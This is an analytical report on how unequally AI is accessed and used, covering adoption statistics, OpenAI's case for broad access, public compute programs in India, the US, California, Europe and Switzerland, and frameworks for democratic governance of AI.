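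MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the United States ranked only 21st of 147 economies in AI adoption, at 33.0%. Microsoft's earlier *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked it 24th, although it leads the world in building models and the infrastructure to run them. A country's companies can therefore dominate the AI industry while most of its people don't use their products.

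Microsoft estimates how many people use AI in each country from anonymized activity on its own platforms, adjusting for the country's devices, internet access and population. It counts people who use selected websites and apps, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, but not AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it assigns the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values for this reason, so comparing those values may show nothing about how people there use AI.

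Official surveys, in which people report their own AI use, can give very different results from Microsoft's estimates. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated nearly equal rates of use in Denmark (28.7%) and Italy (27.8%). Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in 2025. The two sources cover slightly different age ranges, but that can't explain such a large disagreement. Some Danes may use AI mainly inside other software, and some survey respondents may misremember what they used. Until the two methods are reconciled, small differences between countries in either source are weak evidence that AI use is more common in one country than in another.

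In early 2023, about 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had male first names, but women overtook men in fall 2025, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. The balance varies widely by country. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), women are furthest ahead in countries such as Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while use is most heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* also found a gender gap in India, though it had begun to narrow.

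OpenAI doesn't ask users their sex, so it guesses from their names. It leaves out people under 18, names that don't clearly belong to either sex, and countries where it can't classify at least half of the active users.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. But even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text available for training models.

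Better models may reduce this disadvantage. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, an OpenAI model from March 2023 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. A model from August 2024 scored 89% and 80%. The share of people using AI in Japan then rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of the rise to better Japanese. But newer models also improved at other things, such as making images, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much of the rise came from better Japanese.

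Income is the hardest of these characteristics to study, because AI companies rarely know what their users earn. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. That could be true even if higher earners were far more likely to use ChatGPT. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers earn less than $100,000 and 30% of them use ChatGPT, while 80% of the other 20 use it. Then 24 users would earn less than $100,000 and 16 would earn more, although the higher earners would be nearly three times as likely to use ChatGPT.

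Country-level data show a clearer link with income. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose use is proportional to that population scores 1. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. A country with a large population can still rank high in total use even if only a small part of that population uses Claude. India ranked second to the United States that November, with 5.8% of all Claude use, according to Anthropic's brief on the country.

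### Whether the gap is closing

OpenAI says the global adoption gap is closing, while Microsoft says it is widening. Both can be right because they measure the gap differently.

Microsoft measures the gap in AI use between the Global North and South in percentage points. This gap grew from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, when 28.8% of people in the North and 16.2% in the South used AI. But the ratio of the Northern rate to the Southern one barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78, because use grew by nearly the same proportion in both.

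OpenAI looks at growth since July 2023 and changes in countries' ranks by messages per person. Countries that start with low use can more easily show high growth rates. If use rises from 1% to 4% in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, the first grows faster, but the gap between them widens from 19 percentage points to 36. A change in rank can be even less informative, since Peru can overtake a neighbor without getting any closer to Singapore's level of use.

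The two companies also count different products. OpenAI's figures cover only the ChatGPT plans that individuals buy or use for free. They leave out its coding tool Codex and its services for companies and schools, so they understate use at work and in education, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). If rich countries have more of those customers, OpenAI's figures will make AI use look more equal across countries than it is.

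### Counting users and counting use

A person who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month and a programmer who runs AI agents all day both count as users. The Gini coefficient can show how much difference this makes. It measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person or group has everything. For *n* groups of equal size, arranged from the smallest amount *x*₁ to the largest *x*ₙ:

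G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1)/n

Suppose a country has five income groups of equal size, in which 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of people use AI. The percentages add up to 150, and the sum in the brackets is 10 + 40 + 90 + 160 + 250 = 550. The Gini coefficient is therefore 1,100/750 − 1.2, or about 0.27.

Now suppose that users in the five groups consume 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 units of AI each. For every 100 people, the groups then consume 10, 20, 30, 80 and 500 units. The total is 640 and the sum in the brackets is 2,960, so the Gini coefficient is 5,920/3,200 − 1.2, or 0.65. The richest group has a third of the users but 78% of the consumption, so counting users greatly understates the inequality.

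Both figures also leave out inequality within the groups, because they treat everyone in a group as having the group's average. Calculated across individuals, the Gini coefficient would be 0.70 for being a user, since 70% of people do not use the services, and 0.84 for consumption. Analysts comparing two Gini coefficients therefore need to check that both cover the same units, such as people or income groups.

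Actual consumption is uneven too. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations with Claude to the occupations that usually involve such work. Conversations in the highest-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the lowest-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Pharmacists are one exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their work used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

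These figures describe tasks because Anthropic can't see users' salaries, and an intern may do a manager's task. They also compare single conversations, so the difference per person will be larger than 2.07 if people in well-paid jobs also start more conversations.

### OpenAI's argument for putting AI in everyone's hands

OpenAI, the AI company with the most users, makes the best-known argument that access spreads power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures. A handful of companies could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or people everywhere could hold that power in a decentralized way. OpenAI prefers the second and aims to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

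The argument for broad access is that AI makes its users more capable, so if only a few people have it, they can outdo everyone else in business, research and politics. Giving everyone access would prevent this. People can also use AI to create things of value, so broad access should spread wealth. OpenAI says it is buying huge amounts of compute and lowering its costs partly to make broad access possible.

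Altman doesn't claim that access is enough. The principles also call for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, so that laboratories don't make them alone. But companies can provide access without giving up any decisions. Access alone could spread power only if most people had AI about as good as that of the most powerful actors, if they gained from using it, and if providers couldn't take it away.

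### Unequal models

A tenant can use a free chatbot to find an illegal clause in a lease, but a landlord with thousands of apartments and a better model can have AI agents draft every lease and contest every complaint. The tenant is better off than before, but may have lost power relative to the landlord.

Better models reach some users much more than others. Anthropic found that Opus, the model line it treats as its most capable in the June data, served 54% of sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products. This doesn't prove that ordinary users lack a model they need, because some tasks, such as writing a recipe, don't require the strongest one. To find out, Anthropic would have to count the people who wanted Opus but couldn't afford it or had reached their usage limit.

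Some differences in access depend on who the customer is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, but ordinary customers can't get it by paying more.

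There are good safety reasons for giving some users access to a model before others. A model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help a criminal find the same flaws, and if the hospital gets the model first, it has time to fix them. OpenAI names cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as risks of the most advanced models, and supports expanding "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defense.

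Restricting access also has drawbacks. The company decides who is trustworthy, and it may find a large bank easier to check than a small clinic in Malawi. It can also misjudge the danger. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now calls the worry misplaced. Companies could make their decisions easier to judge by publishing how many organizations apply for access to restricted models, how many they accept, broken down by size and country, and whether anyone outside the company hears appeals.

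A developer also gets new models before any customer. The internal-to-public gap is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and the day outsiders can use that model or an equally good one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it in March 2023, a gap of up to seven months. OpenAI spent much of that time testing the model and making it safer, so a shorter gap wouldn't necessarily have been better.

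At the pace of progress in Mozilla's data, a model seven months ahead of another can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the other model can. A developer can run many copies of a new model at once, while its customers face limits and pay for each request. A billion people with last year's model might be unable to compete with a small group that has a much better model and most of the chips.

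### Who gains from using AI

Experiments have found that AI can help either the weakest or the strongest workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could show beginners what the best agents already knew.

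*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, found the opposite pattern in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, but struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

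The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question and can check it against what the customer says next. A shop owner who asks how to save a failing business has to judge whether the advice is good, and then needs money and time to follow it. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in both studies and may give better advice on hard problems, but they wouldn't give an owner the money to follow it.

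The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* that Claude users get better results the longer they have used it, which could favor people who started early. OpenAI found that after six months, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of the improvement in results may be only apparent, because people who get poor answers tend to give up, which leaves the more successful users in the data.

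The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes sharp differences in how well countries turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and public services. It attributes these differences partly to weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions, and recommends cheap AI systems that governments and firms adapt to local languages and needs. On this view, many poor countries would gain more from a modest model that works in the local language than from access to frontier models.

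It is still unclear whether AI use is increasing inequality between countries. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use is higher in countries with higher output per person, although use is converging across American states. The *Financial Times* took this as a warning that rich countries' greater use could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) replies that Anthropic's research doesn't really support the headline. The objection is fair, because the data show where people use Claude, and a claim about inequality also needs evidence about what they gain from it.

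Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean higher income or more power. If a support agent resolves 15% more problems per hour, the company may raise the agent's pay, cut its prices, keep the extra profit or employ fewer agents. The experiment measured the agents' work, so it can't show how the company and its workers would divide the gain in the long run.

### What happens when access ends

Users can come to depend on AI within months. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI blocked it in Italy in response to an order from the country's data protection authority. It restored the service about four weeks later. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first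 two working days of the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose sharply.

In this case a government caused the withdrawal, and users had little warning. Companies also choose where to operate. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. A provider can also reduce access less visibly by raising the price, lowering the limits or replacing a model with a cheaper one, a change users may not notice. Altman says OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", so OpenAI doesn't promise permanent access even in its own principles.

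Defenders of hosted AI can reply that competition makes it costly for providers to withdraw access. If OpenAI treats its customers badly, they can take their money to Google, Anthropic or a company that hosts an open model. Many companies already use more than one model. People in poor countries also have alternatives, and use of DeepSeek is growing in Africa, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*.

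This reply is convincing when a single company acts on its own. Suppose three providers serve a country, and each independently has a 5% chance of leaving it in a given year. The chance that all three leave that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that their home government orders all three to leave, that chance rises to at least 2%, which is 160 times as high. Providers based in different countries protect users against such an order much better than three based in California.

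Competition also gives less protection to people who bring in little money. A company may save money by cutting off a million free users in a poor country. If every leading developer considers a capability too dangerous for general release, customers can't get it by switching. Competition then protects their access to ordinary AI, but only the developers and the organizations they approve can use the strongest capabilities.

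### The four questions for broad access

Broad access adds many users but almost no independent operators. A startup that builds its own application on a hosted model adds an actor at the application layer, but it still depends on the model provider, which can withdraw access at any time unless a contract or law prevents it. Being able to switch to a rival service reduces the harm to customers but doesn't give them a right to the original service.

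Users can leave a provider, but they can't block or reverse what it does. AI may help journalists and campaigners investigate a powerful company or organize against it, but the company and its allies can use AI to investigate and organize too, often with better models and more compute.

Access does best on the fourth question. Downloaded weights become outdated as better models are released, whereas a hosted service can give every user a new model on the day it comes out. This benefit lasts only as long as the provider keeps offering its best models at prices people can pay. Broad access may therefore spread wealth, if users rather than their employers and suppliers keep the gains. It does little to limit political power, and it can increase dependence when most users choose the same company.

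Adoption rates are the easiest measure to find, but they are most useful when analysts report the gap between groups both in percentage points and as a ratio. A Gini coefficient of compute used per person would give much more information about inequality. Companies have the data to calculate it, but they would need to combine their records to avoid counting people with several accounts more than once. The best simple measure for the affordable-account step is the yearly price of a plan that includes the strongest model sold to the public, divided by each country's output per person.

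The most important number for concentration risk is the internal-to-public gap, the time between a developer's staff first using a model and its general release. Outsiders can't calculate it without the developers' help. Developers could report both dates for each model and the reason for any delay. Another useful figure is the notice period, the number of days' warning a provider must give before it ends a service or raises its price. Customers can compare this with the time they would need to move to another provider. A hospital that needs 90 days to switch but is entitled to only 30 days' notice could be without a working system for 60 days.

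## Public computing power and publicly built models

Governments can subsidize chips, own computers or train AI models themselves. Supporters say this lets more people build AI as well as use it. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of chips for months, which few universities or startups can afford. PIB, the Indian government's press bureau, contrasts India, which subsidizes chips, with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced infrastructure and so shape "who gets to innovate".

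Public bodies can provide computing power or models in three ways, which differ in how secure users' access is. Under a subsidy, the government pays part of an approved user's bill for renting machines from a private company, and either the company or the government can end the arrangement. Under public ownership, a public body owns the machines and decides who may use them. A public body can also train and release a model, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded.

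### India's shared chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which provides the subsidized chips, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the program had 38,231 GPUs and 190 approved projects. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reported that 78 of the projects were with government entities and 46 with startups and other small businesses. According to Elets eGov, the government has announced another 20,000 GPUs.

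The government doesn't own most of these chips. Private cloud companies bid to rent out their machines, and the Mission subsidizes approved users, according to veda.ng. The site also concludes that the advertised price of 65 rupees an hour buys only entry-level chips, because the lowest bid for an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, was 153 rupees. But the advertised price may be an average after subsidy. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* puts the average price at 115.85 rupees, which a 40% subsidy would reduce to about 70. The same subsidy would reduce the lowest H100 bid to about 92 rupees, still far below the world price of around 259.

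The program's main weakness is low take-up. According to veda.ng, The Economic Times reported on an official letter that put the number of committed GPUs at 33,099. The Mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. By February 2026 the Mission had received 3.9% of its budget. Idle chips don't help anyone build AI, so the number in use is a better measure of the program's size than the number committed.

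### The United States and California

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a two-year pilot in January 2024. It serves researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The NSF says the pilot supported over 800 research projects. In September 2026, the agency announced a permanent operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

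Reports of the center's budget differ by a factor of five. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) described a plan to spend $35 million a year for up to five years. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), which cites the award number, gives $35 million for all five years. The second figure is probably right because it describes the award, not the plan. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, the resulting $7 million a year would rent fewer than 300 GPUs around the clock. But the center mainly handles coordination, training and user support, while its partners supply the machines. The advocacy group California Compute puts the pilot's capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s.

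California's CalCompute has no chips yet. The state's 2025 AI safety law, *CA SB53*, calls for a consortium to design a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", within the University of California if possible. The provision takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it, and the 2026 budget included none. An independent group then assembled a consortium with a state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The group, also called CalCompute, asked donors for about $13,700 to help write the report due to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

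In November the agency called for a publicly owned computer, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. New York has moved faster, with a $400 million university consortium called Empire AI (CalMatters, 2025). Some California colleges are also setting up their own data centers while continuing to work with commercial providers (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*).

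### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It oversees 19 "AI factories" that offer free support to startups and small businesses, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger sites, called gigafactories. *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times the power of Europe's current centers.

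Industry-led consortia would build and run the gigafactories, and public authorities would promise in advance to buy computing time. The gigafactories are therefore closer to India's subsidies than to public ownership. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating countries must at least match them. For €3 billion of equipment, the EU could promise up to €510 million. So far the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

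The Commission received no bids at first and moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Consortia raising billions of euros may well bid at the last minute, so the lack of early bids is only weak evidence that companies don't want to build the sites. Even on the original timetable, with winners chosen in early 2027 and given 18 months to begin operations, the first gigafactories would have opened in the second half of 2028.

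### A publicly trained model

Switzerland has gone further and built a model. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer, using 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has well under 100,000 speakers. About 40% of the text was not in English.

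Apertus is a full release under a permissive license, so outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the training, and anyone can inspect the data. Its developers also excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training. A public developer can set different data rules from those of commercial developers, though each added restriction leaves less text to train on.

### What a public program could train

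The compute needed to train a model is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the larger Apertus model therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Grok 4 came out two months before Apertus and took about 80 times as much compute.

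An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take at this rate. OpenAI's figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in July 2025 that the company would have well over a million GPUs running by the end of the year. It probably has many more now.

| Chips | Time to train at GPT-4's scale | Time to train at Grok 4's scale |
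|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one Indian startup's allocation) | 148 days | 9.7 years |
| 5,000 (NAIRR pilot) | 122 days | 7.9 years |
| 38,231 (all of IndiaAI's chips) | 16 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 (one planned European gigafactory) | 6 days | 145 days |
| 1 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 15 hours | 14 days |

OpenAI had at least 26 times as many chips as IndiaAI offers, and 135 times as many as IndiaAI's users were running. The real gap is probably wider, because the table counts every chip as an H100 and IndiaAI's pool includes weaker ones. IndiaAI's chips also belong to several companies, so no one could easily use them all for a single model.

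Sarvam AI, an Indian startup, reportedly received the smallest allocation in the table, for six months. That is enough compute to train a model on GPT-4's scale, and developers have learned since GPT-4 to train much better models with the same compute. A program of this size can therefore train a useful national model but can't match frontier models. A gigafactory could have trained Grok 4 in five months, but by the time one opens, frontier models will almost certainly take far more compute to train.

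### Where the machines are and whose chips they use

A computer inside a country's borders may still belong to a foreign company and run on foreign chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, therefore examines separately where the machines are, who owns them and who supplies their chips. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025, using data from the University of Oxford, that only 32 countries had large AI data centers. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations used for AI work.

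Governments have since added capacity, but very unevenly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 85 AI supercomputers with public or mixed ownership in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, but only 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa and 2 in South Asia. These counts don't reflect the size of the machines. Private owners still hold most large-scale capacity. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

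Public programs are least independent in their chips. Alps belongs to the Swiss public but runs on Nvidia's chips. According to the Indian government's Digital India site, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The European Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) also points out that the chips will remain American.

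Public ownership still gives some protection, because the country keeps the chips it has already bought. A subsidy gives less, since a private owner can rent its machines to somebody else when the contract ends. NAIRR's users also depend on continued contributions from companies, including those whose models they may want to criticize.

### Whether the money goes to the firms that already dominate

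Critics object that public compute programs send public money to the companies whose power they are supposed to reduce. In India, the subsidy passes through cloud companies, which buy chips mainly from foreign suppliers. If those chips are scarce, the subsidy may also raise their price, so that sellers keep part of the benefit. Making cloud companies bid against one another limits how much of the subsidy they can keep, but it does not limit the price Nvidia charges them.

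The gigafactories could strengthen the dominant cloud companies even more directly. Open Future points out that the tender lets global cloud providers be anchor customers, the large early customers whose contracts make a site viable. Services these companies run there may not have to meet all of the site's sovereignty conditions. Other demand in Europe may be too low to fill the sites' capacity, so public money could help build data centers that mostly serve Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

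The tender requires sites that begin with a few large customers to present a plan, with deadlines, for serving more of Europe's own AI industry. It also guarantees public authorities a share of the computing time. These safeguards are hard to enforce against a site that would go bankrupt without its largest customer. A public owner could avoid this problem by building a smaller computer that it can fill with its own users, but that computer would train smaller models.

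### Who gets the machine time

India received more than 500 proposals to build models and selected 12, according to PIB, an acceptance rate of less than 2.4%. If the government had divided Sarvam's 4,096 chips equally among 500 applicants, each would have had about eight, too few to train a large language model, so the low rate doesn't prove that the selection was unfair. A program meant to create new developers has to turn most applicants down, which makes it important who chooses and by what criteria.

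PIB calls all 12 winners startups, but one is Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab, part of one of India's largest technology companies. The lab may have had the best proposal, but its parent company could have paid for the chips. Comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out is one way to check whether a subsidy creates new developers. If most of those applicants trained similar models anyway, the subsidy saved companies money without adding many developers.

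The terms of the subsidy are also hard to establish. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed source who says the government pays the full cost of compute for training foundation models. But veda.ng cites press figures for Sarvam that show a subsidy of 987 million rupees on a bill of 2,467 million, or 40%. The government may later convert that subsidy into a 1–2% stake in the company, which would give the public a small claim on its returns.

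California's law would give outsiders some influence over these choices. Of the consortium's 14 members, three would represent labor organizations and three would come from groups such as consumer advocates. The consortium would recommend how to decide which users and projects get computing time. The provision isn't in force, so the group now writing the report didn't have to meet those membership rules. It includes researchers from seven California universities.

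### What a small public supplier can do

A public supplier can be useful without matching OpenAI. Many research projects need tens or hundreds of chips, and a small program can support them even if no company expects to profit. Publicly built models such as Apertus may be useful for small languages in the same way. Romansh has too few speakers to be an attractive market, but a public university may consider the language worth the effort. Showing that Romansh speakers benefit would still require testing whether Apertus serves them better than commercial models do.

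Oversight also needs much less compute than training. The California agency wants CalCompute to let independent researchers test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack with an open model costs $46, so $1 million would pay for over 21,000 runs. But however many chips the state owns, researchers can't examine a closed model properly unless its developer cooperates or the law requires it to.

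### The four questions for public supply

Public supply can add developers who don't need a leading company's permission to train a model. India has funded up to 12 such developers, and Switzerland has shown that universities can train a model themselves. A publicly owned computer also adds an independent cloud supplier, which a subsidy generally doesn't. No program described here adds an independent maker of advanced chips.

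A chip company can't easily take back chips it has sold, but it can refuse to supply the next generation, and companies that lend computing time to NAIRR can stop lending it. The government can also withdraw researchers' access to public computing, which gives it power over those who criticize it. But no one can take back the weights of a model like Apertus from people who have already downloaded them.

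People can use computing time to produce evidence that a regulator or a court uses to block or reverse what a leading company does, but computing time alone doesn't give anyone that power.

The effect of public computing power fades unless governments keep paying for it, since chips age and each generation of frontier models needs more of them. CalCompute stalled because one year's budget left it out. Public computing power reduces dependence and market power mostly in work outside frontier AI. It does little to reduce the concentration of wealth, and it can increase the state's political power if officials alone decide who can build models.

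| Indicator | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of compute | Publicly controlled capacity ÷ all AI capacity in the country, in H100 equivalents | 20,000 of 500,000 would be 4% |
| Use of committed chips | Chips that users are running ÷ chips committed | IndiaAI: 7,418 of 33,099, or 22% |
| Share of applicants served | Applicants who received machine time ÷ all applicants | IndiaAI's model builders: at most 2.4% |
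| Waiting time | Median days from application to first use | See below |
| Reliance on one chip supplier | Largest supplier's share of the program's capacity | 100% if every chip is Nvidia's |

A measure of waiting time has to include applicants who are still waiting. Suppose 100 researchers apply, 40 get machine time after 20 days, and the other 60 have heard nothing after 200 days. The median wait is 20 days among those who got time, but more than 200 days among all applicants.

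## Public governance: what counts as democratic control

Public governance means that the people a decision affects share in making it as equals. Public ownership does not guarantee this, because a government can own a supercomputer and still let a few officials decide who uses it. Ovadya and colleagues require equality only at "an essential stage" of the process, so experts may still write the options and officials may still carry out the result. In an election, that stage is the vote, where each person's ballot counts the same regardless of wealth.

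It is hard to say whom a decision affects. Lin's *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* starts from the all-affected principle, that people should have some power over decisions that will affect them. AI may affect almost everyone, so Lin treats the principle as an aspiration. Existing public bodies fall well short of it. Americans elect the Congress that may one day regulate OpenAI, but ChatGPT users in India and Brazil have no vote in US elections.

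### Being heard, proposing, blocking and deciding

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to argue for political candidates. If it surveys the public first, people are heard. If a citizens' panel can draft a rule that the company must either adopt or formally reject, the panel can propose. If the panel can forbid the feature, it can block. If it can write a rule that the company has to follow, it can decide. A panel that can only block bad products has no power to make anyone build a better one.

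Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework ranks how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed over to a democratic process. They modeled it partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, and they illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What the public can do | How the persuasion rules come about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing formal | The company writes them alone |
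| 1 | Inform | The company asks for recommendations, then writes the rules |
| 2 | Specify | The public writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Bind | The public's rules take effect unless they prove infeasible |
| 4 | Initiate | A set event, such as the launch of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
| 5 | Govern the process | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to revise the rules |

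At level 3, a company can avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking the question; level 4 prevents this. The scale has no separate place for a public veto. A regulator that can forbid a release but can't rewrite the product has more power than a level 1 panel but less influence over the details than a level 2 panel, so an observer should record the power to block separately.

A level applies to one kind of decision. A company could let the public write binding rules on persuasion and still decide alone which models to release. The level also doesn't measure the quality of the process, which Ovadya and colleagues assess separately by asking, for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at level 4 for those decisions, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums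 are meant to be representative, but they only advise. Binding a company to a badly informed panel's decision could be worse than keeping the panel advisory.

Most decisions about AI don't need democratic control. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for making a decision publicly is strongest when it harms or benefits outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the effects on them are large enough to justify the effort. Releasing a model that could help criminals attack hospitals meets all three conditions, while the tone of a writing assistant meets none if users can switch. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about calls for "democratic" AI that would push everyone toward the same values. These conditions partly address that worry, because there is no reason to vote on what all assistants should be like if each user can choose one that suits them.

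### A poll, resident assessors and a takeover

A company that polls its users and then decides has reached level 1 at most. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticizes OpenAI's call for public input on these grounds. OpenAI wanted representative groups to discuss difficult questions, but those questions didn't include who decides on new releases or who gets the money, and OpenAI didn't have to follow the answers. Users are also the wrong group for some decisions, since a model can harm people who have never used it.

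Being heard may still have value. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people have a claim to be heard even when it doesn't improve the outcome. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Those groups could have changed the result, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a poll that gives people no power over the decision would have the same effect. Wielinga and Buijsman insist that decision-makers must both give people a say and take their needs seriously.

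Outside assessors working inside a company provide oversight, but not public governance. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication. The assessors can embarrass a company, but they can't stop a release, and voters can't replace them.

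The work of independent monitors inside AI companies could become part of public governance if the law changed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, calls such monitors one of the most promising ideas and wants legislation to require them everywhere. The same monitors would be serving a public authority if they reported to an elected government's regulator that could block a model based on their findings.

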